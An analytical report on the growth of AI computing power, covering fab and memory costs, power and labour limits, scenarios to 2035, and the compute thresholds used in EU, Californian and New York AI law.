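Rock's law holds that the cost of a chip fab doubles every four years, but actual costs have doubled about every seven. A leading fab cost around $1 billion in the mid-1990s, and TSMC's original plan for three fabs in Arizona came to about $65 billion, or $22 billion each. If costs had doubled every four years, one fab would now cost about $180 billion.

Lithography is a large part of the cost of making chips. A standard EUV machine costs roughly €200 million and a High-NA machine about €350 million. TSMC plans to start using High-NA machines in 2030, when its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects their cost to be suitable for mass production. These machines expose half as much area at once as standard EUV machines, a limitation that the larger masks TSMC intends to introduce in 2031 could help with.

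TSMC has budgeted $60–64 billion for capital spending in 2026. In the third quarter it spent $13.8 billion, about 30 per cent of its revenue. Few companies could match that, so high fab costs help keep the industry concentrated. These costs also make TSMC cautious, and in October it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44 per cent but left its capital budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). It still expects to spend considerably more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years.

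Unused capacity in a fab is expensive because the cost of the fab has to be recovered from fewer wafers. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion, can process 30,000 wafers a month and has to earn back its cost in five years. At full output it makes 1.8 million wafers in that time, so each wafer has to bring in about $11,000 to cover the fab alone, before staff, materials or electricity. If customers want only half the output, the figure rises to about $22,000, which is more than Epoch AI's estimated price for a 3-nanometre wafer.

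### Why memory makers fear overbuilding

Memory makers face the most severe form of this risk. Ordinary DRAM from one manufacturer can usually replace another's, so producers compete mainly on price. When memory is scarce, prices rise and every producer builds new fabs. These open at about the same time, often after demand has weakened, and owners keep running them because most of the money has already been spent. Prices then collapse. SK Hynix lost 7.7 trillion won in 2023, during the last downturn, but made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

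This history helps explain why supply was slow to respond to AI. Deloitte's outlook for 2026 described memory makers as wary of overbuilding and increasing capital spending only modestly, with much of it going to research and development. It also forecast memory revenue of about $200 billion for the year, but SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron together took in about $240 billion in their latest quarter alone, at October exchange rates. Companies have to plan fabs years ahead using forecasts this unreliable.

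Producers now want customers to share the risk. Micron has signed 26 long-term agreements that oblige buyers to pay whether or not they take the memory, and customers have backed them with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. With demand secured, Micron plans to invest about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second half. Most of the increase will go to new buildings. SK Hynix also plans to spend much more in 2027, but it will build the shells of its new fabs early, then open clean rooms and install machines as demand requires, according to Kwon and Park (2026), in *SK Hynix: DRAM and HBM sold out through 2029* (in Korean).

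These contracts make a sudden collapse less likely but don't rule it out. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) still lists future overcapacity among the risks, and *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business* (Hsiao, 2026) says the boom-and-bust pattern is giving way "for now". A glut would matter to regulators because it would make AI chips cheaper without any technical advance. Micron's gross margin is 87 per cent, so it could cut its average price by more than four-fifths and still cover its production costs.

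### When wafer prices rise faster than density

A new node makes computing cheaper only if the extra performance outweighs the higher price of the wafer:

**logic cost per unit of compute = wafer price ÷ (working dies per wafer × FLOP/s per die)**

When TSMC moved from 5 to 3 nanometres, Epoch AI's median wafer price rose by 14 per cent, from $17,500 to $20,000. Logic density rose by 60 to 70 per cent, so the cost of a logic transistor fell by about 30 per cent. The SRAM cell did not shrink on N3E, one of TSMC's 3-nanometre processes, so each bit of on-chip memory became about 14 per cent more expensive.

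At 2 nanometres, it is much harder to keep the cost per transistor from rising. TSMC promises a density gain of a little over 15 per cent over 3 nanometres, so each transistor would be more expensive if a wafer cost more than about $23,000. At $26,000, or 30 per cent above the 3-nanometre price, each transistor would cost 13 per cent more (1.30 ÷ 1.15).

The effect on the whole chip is much smaller, because logic accounts for only 13 per cent of component cost. The table starts from a chip whose components cost 100 units, split according to Epoch AI's estimates for late 2025. Die area, clock speed and yield stay the same, and computing power rises in proportion to the number of transistors.

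| | Old node | New node, same memory and packaging | New node, everything else grows with compute | As before, and HBM costs 50% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 100 | 115 | 115 | 115 |
| Logic | 13 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| HBM | 63 | 63 | 72 | 109 |
| Packaging and other parts | 24 | 24 | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 104 | 117 | 153 |
| **Cost per unit of compute** | **1.00** | **0.90** | **1.02** | **1.33** |

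If the designer keeps the same memory and packaging, each unit of compute costs 10 per cent less, even though each transistor costs more. But that chip has less memory and bandwidth per operation, which makes it worse at inference. If memory and packaging grow with computing power, the cost per unit of compute rises by 2 per cent. A 50 per cent rise in HBM prices adds far more to the cost than the new wafer does. At late-2025 component shares, the price of memory has more effect than the price of the newest wafers on how quickly AI hardware gets cheaper.

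### Skilled labour

Companies can buy memory and machines, but the people who run fabs need years of training. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the talent shortage especially constrains front-end manufacturing, the stage that forms circuits on blank wafers. This stage involves complex processes, many machines and high quality standards, so fabs need workers with specialised skills and clean-room experience.

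*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a 2023 paper, estimated that Nvidia could buy capacity for about 100,000 more AI chips within months or years. By its estimate, about ten million more would take three to five years, because TSMC would have to build fabs and its suppliers would have to build chipmaking tools. A billion would require training many more engineers and technicians and expanding power plants, neon extraction and the factories that make the tools.

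Better chips have since made some of those orders easier to fill. The roughly 800,000 TPUs that Google shipped in the third quarter of 2026 have the computing power of more than six million A100s, the unit the paper used. Estimates of the labour needed for a given amount of compute must therefore allow for progress in chip design.

*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, 2025) concludes that shortages of skilled workers make it unlikely that manufacturing capacity alone will provide more than 10³⁶ FLOP of cumulative compute by 2034. This makes some near-term scenarios for transformative AI less likely. The paper still considers a significant expansion of manufacturing plausible.

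The limit of 10³⁶ FLOP is very high. An H100 at full speed performs about 3 × 10²² 16-bit operations a year, so it would take about 32 trillion years to reach the limit. Suppose the world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and the stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year until the end of 2034. Running without a break over those nine years, all those chips would perform about 2 × 10³⁴ operations, about 40 times fewer than the limit. Reaching the limit would require the stock to grow about fivefold every year. The result is therefore evidence against an extreme acceleration in chip production, but it gives regulators no reason to expect labour shortages to slow growth below its recent pace.

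The constraint also depends on fabs continuing to need many skilled people, and AI might take over some of their work. The forum post *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* considers AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, and doubts that even this would make much difference. Such a system could help design chips, plan production and analyze defects. Without capable robots, people would still have to build the fabs and install and repair the machines.

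## How fast will AI computing power grow?

Estimates of the growth in AI computing power range from 2.5-fold to fivefold a year. They differ mainly because they measure different things: the chips sold in a quarter, all the chips in existence, the largest data centre or the largest training run. A tenfold increase takes 1.4 years at the fastest rate and 2.5 years at the slowest, so a regulator who uses the wrong rate can misjudge how long a rule will last.

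### Four growth rates

| Quantity | Recent size | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capacity sold | about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 | 2.5× since 2024 | 9 months |
| Installed stock | about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | 3.3× on average since 2022, 2.6× in the latest year | 7 months, now about 9 |
| Largest data centre | 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 | 3.3× since August 2024 | 7 months |
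| Largest training runs | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest known run | 5× since 2020 | 5 months |

Sales of new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant. Any such slowdown may only reflect a gap between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

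The installed stock is the sum of all past sales, so its growth rate has to approach that of sales. The stock tripled in 2025, from about 7 million H100-equivalents to 20 million. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add 33 million and bring the stock to 53 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. That is close to the latest yearly growth of 2.6-fold on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. The average of 3.3-fold since 2022 is therefore too high to use in a forecast.

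These totals are approximate because most of Epoch AI's sales estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. The totals include retired chips, but this matters little while most chips are less than two years old. They also include some chips that are still waiting to be installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025.

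The largest data centre in August 2024 was a Google site with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. In November 2026 it was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The growth rate over that period is estimated from only ten observations, each of a new record size. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely margins of error, 90 per cent of the resulting rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

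In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Growth from Colossus 2's current size to Hyperion's projected size would be about 2.2-fold a year. The largest site may not be the largest training cluster, because its owner can divide it among many jobs.

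### What outsiders know about the largest training runs

Training compute has grown fastest, but recent data on it are the weakest. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2020 (90 per cent confidence interval). The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Companies rarely publish the training compute of closed models, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on such models after early 2025.

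If the largest training runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. Hardware for a run of that size exists. Colossus 2 could perform about 9 × 10²⁷ 8-bit operations in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

But developers don't always use their hardware for one large run. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, developers had found that teaching a model to reason after its main training brought huge gains, so they used their limited compute for that. This later stage was small at first, so developers could triple it without adding much to the total. Once it takes up most of a run, tripling it nearly triples the whole run. Epoch AI expected total training compute to start rising again with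 GPT-6. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but outsiders can only estimate whether it took more compute to train.

Training runs have been able to grow faster than the world's stock of chips because each run uses only a small share of it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5 per cent of the stock while it is under way.

### How Epoch AI's 2024 forecast has fared

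In 2024, Epoch AI forecast training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, a continuation of the existing trend. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute was growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI calculated how large a run each of four limits would allow, assuming that a run lasts two to nine months and that one developer can get 10 to 40 per cent of the available power or chips.

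| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | largest sites approaching 1 gigawatt |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | growing faster than forecast |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | sales in the upper half of the forecast range, but components scarce |
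| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | human text running short, generated data replacing it |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | still distant |

Epoch AI expected power to run short before chips did, but the power supply has grown faster than it assumed. It forecast that the capacity of North American AI data centres would grow about 47 per cent a year from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023, reaching about 6.5 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the AI chips sold worldwide would draw more than 10 gigawatts, and servers, cooling and other equipment roughly double that. The United States has about 72 per cent of AI compute, so its share of that power is around 15 gigawatts, or twice the forecast. Some of those chips were not yet running, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain it.

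The assumption that training runs would get longer has proved less accurate. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 27 megawatts for 72 days. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power required from 5,000 times Llama's to about 200 times, or roughly 6 gigawatts. *AI in 2030* found that frontier runs had settled at around two months. If runs stay as short as Llama's, one of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will need about 17 gigawatts, even with the same efficiency gains.

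Epoch AI assumed that chip output would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year and the speed of each chip by 44 per cent. At those rates, new computing capacity would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The actual rate is 2.5-fold. High-bandwidth memory is sold out for 2027 and advanced logic is also scarce, so chips may now limit growth more than power does.

Data was the most uncertain of the four. Epoch AI estimates that people have written between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens of public text, which the largest training runs could use up before 2030. The limited supply is less of an obstacle when training models to reason, because the models generate most of their own training text. For example, DeepSeek's R1 model started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and produced trillions of tokens of attempts at solving them. This works best where a computer can check the answers, as in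 mathematics and programming.

Training compute could reach the forecast 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 even if growth slows considerably. From Grok 4's level, it would need to grow only threefold a year.

*AI in 2030* reaches a similar conclusion, projecting training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 on clusters that cost around $200 billion. This agreement adds little confidence because both forecasts come from the same organisation and extend the same trend. The report says that a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation, or a shortage of chips or energy could slow growth, while AI that automates research could speed it up.

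### Electricity

Electricity demand grows more slowly than computing power because chips become more efficient. *AI in 2030* projects that the power used for frontier AI will grow 2.1-fold a year and the power used for all AI 1.6-fold a year. It estimates that AI data centres will use about 1.2 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030.

The projected share of 1.2 per cent is probably too low. The world uses about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and 1.2 per cent of that is an average of 41 gigawatts. The AI chips sold by around the end of 2025 needed more than 20 gigawatts at full power, including the equipment around them. If that demand grows 1.6-fold a year, it will reach 41 gigawatts in about 18 months. Actual use is lower because data centres rarely run at full power, but it would have to be much lower for the projection to hold until 2030.

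OpenAI's growth has been even faster. According to Epoch AI, it had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with about threefold a year over the previous two years.

Finding this much power in one place is difficult. In 2024 the largest power station in the United States had a capacity of 6.8 gigawatts, and the nearly 300 data centres in Northern Virginia, the country's main hub, together had connections for about 5 gigawatts. Developers can get around local limits by spreading a training run over several regions. Epoch AI calculated that links of 4 to 20 petabits per second between data centres, in line with existing trends, could support runs of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP or more.

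Developers can also solve much of the power problem by spending money. Epoch AI expected the power infrastructure for a large cluster in 2030 to cost about 40 per cent as much as its GPUs, so a developer who can afford the chips can usually afford the power. Many more companies can build gas turbines and solar farms than the few that can make advanced chips. Epoch AI judged that suppliers could add 100 gigawatts if they planned three to five years ahead. Electricity is therefore more likely to delay growth than to stop it, at least until AI needs hundreds of gigawatts.

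### Longer projects, slower growth

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that computing power would soon grow more slowly, even without a shortage of money or materials, because larger projects take longer:

1. Nobody knows how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and it would probably cost at least a thousand times as much. Investors therefore expand in smaller steps and look at the returns from each one before they pay for the next.
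2. Each step requires a bigger project. A developer who once rented chips now has to build data centres, and later has to pay for new power plants and chip factories.
3. The returns from a step become clear only after the developer has finished the project, trained a model and sold it. Longer projects therefore delay every later decision.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the lead time, from planning a project to using its results. The amounts are a developer's total investment in compute, not the price of the building or factory.

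| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a fab upgraded substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge fab built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

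Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to lead times. At the time, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

The delay is so long because it accumulates. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so each yearly step takes about four months longer than the one before. The first step takes four months longer than planned, the second eight months longer, and so on, which adds up to 60 months, or five years, after five steps.

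This argument applies to a developer's whole stock of compute. Epoch AI thought individual training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if developers moved chips from other work. It also acknowledged that lead times might increase by only half as much.

The slowdown had not appeared in spending by late 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The pause in record-breaking data centres until late 2027 does fit the argument, but one gap between large sites is weak evidence.

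### When the leading labs run out of room

In May 2026, Epoch AI gave a different reason to expect a slowdown. The leading developers' computing power has been growing faster than the world's stock of chips because they have been using a larger share of that stock, which can't exceed 100 per cent.

The next table gives Epoch AI's later estimates of how much compute five developers used in December 2025. Each share is out of an assumed 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide.

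| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

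The five together used about 38 per cent. These figures measure use rather than ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI labs use. Google's cloud customers use about half of its AI compute, and Meta needs many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the estimates come from a model based on figures for power and spending, and partly on guesswork. The numbers for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain.

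If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their chips every year while the world's stock triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles to 40 per cent in two and a half years and passes 80 per cent in five. If the stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, as recent sales suggest, they would need all of it in less than three and a half years. Other developers are competing for the same chips, so the two companies could not keep quadrupling theirs for that long.

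After that, chip production limits how fast the leading developers can add computing power. For them to keep quadrupling their computing power, the industry would have to quadruple the world's total each year. Better chips would provide part of that increase, but Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would still have to more than double annually. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of the world's output. If it doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030.

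The biggest buyers are also reaching the limits of their own income. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would make nearly $700 billion in capital investments in 2026. By June, Epoch AI expected capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. They can spend more by borrowing or raising money from shareholders, but growth then depends on how long outside investors remain confident.

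Under both arguments, computing power would keep growing, but more slowly. Even if spending levels off, each year's purchases add to the existing stock, and each dollar buys more computing power than the year before.

### Could growth stay fast anyway?

Builders have already beaten some of the expected lead times. xAI finished the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical for its size. When Epoch AI made the lead-time argument, it expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects the site to be the world's largest by January 2028. Epoch AI currently estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Developers can save more time by applying for permits before they have the money. But building data centres faster doesn't produce more chips, and a new fab still takes four to five years.

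Revenue could also grow fast enough to pay for the expansion. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and approached $45 billion by May. With revenue rising, investors can see before the next data centre is finished that customers will pay, which is sooner than the lead-time argument implies. Cheaper computing has not reduced total spending so far because, as Axios notes, usage has grown faster than costs have fallen.

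Still, AI developers' revenue is far below the industry's capital spending. *AI in 2030* projects that this revenue will exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if it keeps tripling every year. That much revenue could support capital spending at its current level. To justify spending several trillion dollars a year, AI would have to take over a substantial part of the work for which employers now pay about $60 trillion in wages.

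AI might also speed up the production of its own hardware. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports that OpenAI took nine months to get its own AI chip, Jalapeño, from initial design to tape-out, when a company sends the finished design to the factory. OpenAI says that its models helped, and that this may be the fastest such project ever for an advanced chip. The company's partners planned to start installing the chips on a gigawatt scale at the end of 2026.

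Designing chips faster has a limited effect on total computing power. AI chip performance has been growing about 1.6-fold a year, so if every new generation arrived a year earlier, chips would be about 1.6 times as fast at any given date. This is a one-time gain, smaller than one year's growth in total computing power. Memory and factory capacity are scarcer than designs, and AI can do little to expand them without capable robots. Such robots could arrive in the 2030s, but they are a poor basis for planning rules that have to work before then.

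### Three scenarios to 2035

All three scenarios start at the end of 2026 with a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, 30 million of them bought that year. They assume that the largest training run uses 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times as much as Grok 4's. The true figure could easily be two or three times higher or lower, which would change the later totals by the same factor but not the growth rates. Computing power per dollar grows 32% a year in every scenario, in line with its long-run trend.

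| Growth per year | Trend continues | Gradual slowdown | Flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed stock, 2027–2030 | 2.5× | 2× | 1.57× |
| Installed stock, 2031–2035 | 2.5× | 1.5× | 1.37× |
| Largest training run, 2027–2030 | 4× | 3× | 1.57× |
| Largest training run, 2031–2035 | 2.5× | 1.5× | 1.37× |

In the first scenario, AI chip sales keep growing at their recent pace. The computing power used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, because it can't outgrow the developer's stock of chips for long. After 2030, it grows only as fast as the world's stock of AI chips.

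In the gradual slowdown, lead times are longer and the leading developers have less and less room to grow. Their training runs still grow faster than the stock of computing power until 2030, but by a smaller margin.

If spending stays at its 2026 level, buyers get 1.32 times as much new computing power each year as the year before. The yearly figures in the table are averages because growth starts at 1.8-fold in 2027 and slows as the stock gets larger. The largest run uses the same share of the stock each year.

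| Result, compared with the end of 2026 | Trend continues | Gradual slowdown | Flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed stock, 2030 | 39× (2 billion) | 16× (800 million) | 6× (300 million) |
| Installed stock, 2035 | 3,800× (190 billion) | 120× (6 billion) | 29× (1.4 billion) |
| Largest run, 2030 | 256× (5 × 10²⁹ FLOP) | 81× (1.6 × 10²⁹) | 6× (1.2 × 10²⁸) |
| Largest run, 2035 | 25,000× (5 × 10³¹ FLOP) | 620× (1.2 × 10³⁰) | 29× (6 × 10²⁸) |
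| Stock less than a year old, 2030 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Capital spending in 2030 | $13 trillion | $4 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Power for all AI chips, 2030 | 500 gigawatts | 200 gigawatts | 80 gigawatts |

The stock figures are in H100-equivalents and don't subtract retired chips. If owners retired chips after six years, the 2035 stock in the flat-spending scenario would be 24 times the 2026 stock instead of 29 times. The spending figures start from $1 trillion in 2026. The power figures start from 20 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and assume that efficiency improves 1.3-fold a year.

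In all three scenarios, the cost of a training run of fixed size falls to a third of its 2026 level by 2030 and a twelfth by 2035. If price-performance grew at the faster rate of 49 per cent a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, the cost would fall to a fifth of its 2026 level by 2030.

The trend would be hard to sustain even until 2030. Spending of $13 trillion would be more than a tenth of the world's current economic output, and 500 gigawatts is slightly more than the average output of all US power stations in 2023. Continuing to 2035 would take about $300 trillion a year and four times as much electricity as the world uses now. That could happen only if AI had already transformed the economy. Epoch AI notes that standard economic models predict growth ten or more times faster than today's if AI replaces most human labour. The 2035 figures for this scenario are best read as an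 upper bound.

The gradual slowdown is the most reasonable scenario for planning, although it too requires spending to quadruple by 2030. The largest training run in that scenario in 2030 is close to Epoch AI's 2024 forecast. Assuming 90-day runs in 8-bit arithmetic, it would need about 10 gigawatts, probably spread over several sites. If the trend continued instead, the largest run would need about 30 gigawatts. If spending stayed flat, it would need less than 1 gigawatt and could fit in a single large data centre.

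Spending could also fall, as it has in past technology booms. If it halved in 2027 and stayed there, the stock would still grow 3.5-fold by 2030.

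## How long does a training-compute threshold stay useful?

EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. The largest training run at the time, for Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. If the largest run at the end of 2026 uses 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as the growth scenarios assume, the threshold will have gone from a fifth of the largest run's compute to a two-hundredth in three years.

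As training runs grow, more models cross a fixed compute threshold, including many that are far from the most capable. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given ability without crossing it. Slower growth in computing power would delay the increase in models above the threshold, but algorithms could keep improving even if chips did not.

### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Duties above it | Who can change the number |
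|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against hackers | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Short transparency report and incident reports, plus a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | State legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | State legislature |
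| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in January 2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the federal government | Secretary of Commerce |

The EU attaches the heaviest duties to its compute threshold. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (current to 27 July 2026). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, according to the trade news site PPC Land. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

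Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this by delegated act, which needs no new law, though the European Parliament or the member states can block it. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

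In California, crossing the threshold has milder consequences. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, developers who reach 10²⁶ operations must publish a high-level transparency report for each model. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a foundation model (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025).

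The bill published by the New York State Senate copies California's threshold and revenue test. From 2028, a new office will recommend updates every year. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DWT, notes that New York's Department of Financial Services can make whatever rules it needs to implement the Act, a power that California's agency lacks. The department probably couldn't use that power to change the 10²⁶ threshold, because the number is in the statute. DWT also warns that the federal government may try to strike down both state laws.

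Under the second threshold in the 2023 federal order, cloud companies had to report clusters with fast networks and more than 10²⁰ operations per second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Reaching that speed in 8-bit arithmetic takes about 50,000 H100s, or 80 racks of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

### How many models cross the line?

If the largest training run grows by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to grow tenfold is:

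**years = ln 10 ÷ ln g**

This comes to 1.4 years at fivefold annual growth and 3.3 years at twofold growth. A regulator also needs to know how many other models will cross the threshold after the largest one.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used projections of total AI compute to forecast how many models will exceed given training-compute thresholds. They assumed that AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training models for release. They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP (median 81).

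Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead starts by projecting the size of the largest training run from investment, hardware prices and training time. It then estimates the sizes of the other models from how far models have historically fallen below the largest. The median projection is about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

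The 2030 figure depends heavily on investment and competition. Epoch AI projects 61 models above 10²⁶ if spending on the largest cluster stalls at $30 billion and only three models a year come close to the frontier, and 528 if that spending reaches $1 trillion and more than 50 models a year come close. All these counts leave out lesser-known models and treat a base model and its later versions as one model.

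The models released since then are hard to compare with the forecast because developers no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that might be. Of these, only Grok 3 and, by a speculative estimate, Claude Opus 4 are above 10²⁶. Grok 4 followed in July 2025, bringing the total to three identified models, against a projection of 10 by the start of 2026. When Epoch AI inferred a model's compute from its test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so it could easily have put some models on the wrong side of a threshold.

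One assumption behind such forecasts, that training compute would keep growing as before, failed for GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that the model would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, the main stage of training, if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern. OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5. But about 32,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, and each of the five leading developers was using the equivalent of roughly 600,000 or more in December 2025. A total of 30 models by the start of 2027 is therefore plausible, though nobody outside the companies can confirm it. Ansari points out that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report.

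A pattern in Kumar and Manning's data makes longer projections easier. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 per cent of training compute, and models in the next size band down used about 9 per cent. A model ten times as large needs ten times the compute, so the two bands held roughly equal numbers of models. Each time the largest models grow tenfold, a fixed threshold covers one more band, or about 15 more models a year by their forecast.

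If training compute grows fourfold a year, this rule of thumb gives about 95 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 81. The table applies the rule to the three growth scenarios.

| | End of 2026 | 2030, trend continues | 2030, gradual slowdown | 2030, flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years for the largest run to grow tenfold | – | 1.7 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
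| Largest run, compared with 10²⁶ FLOP | 20× | 5,000× | 1,600× | 120× |
| New models a year above 10²⁶ | 20 | 55 | 50 | 30 |
| New models a year above 10²⁵ | 35 | 70 | 65 | 45 |

The number of models grows much more slowly than the size of the largest run. Even on the fastest path, a regulator would have two to three times as many models to oversee in 2030 as in 2026, which a well-staffed office could handle. The real figures will be higher, particularly near the EU's threshold, because both forecasts leave out many smaller models.

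### What does it cost to cross?

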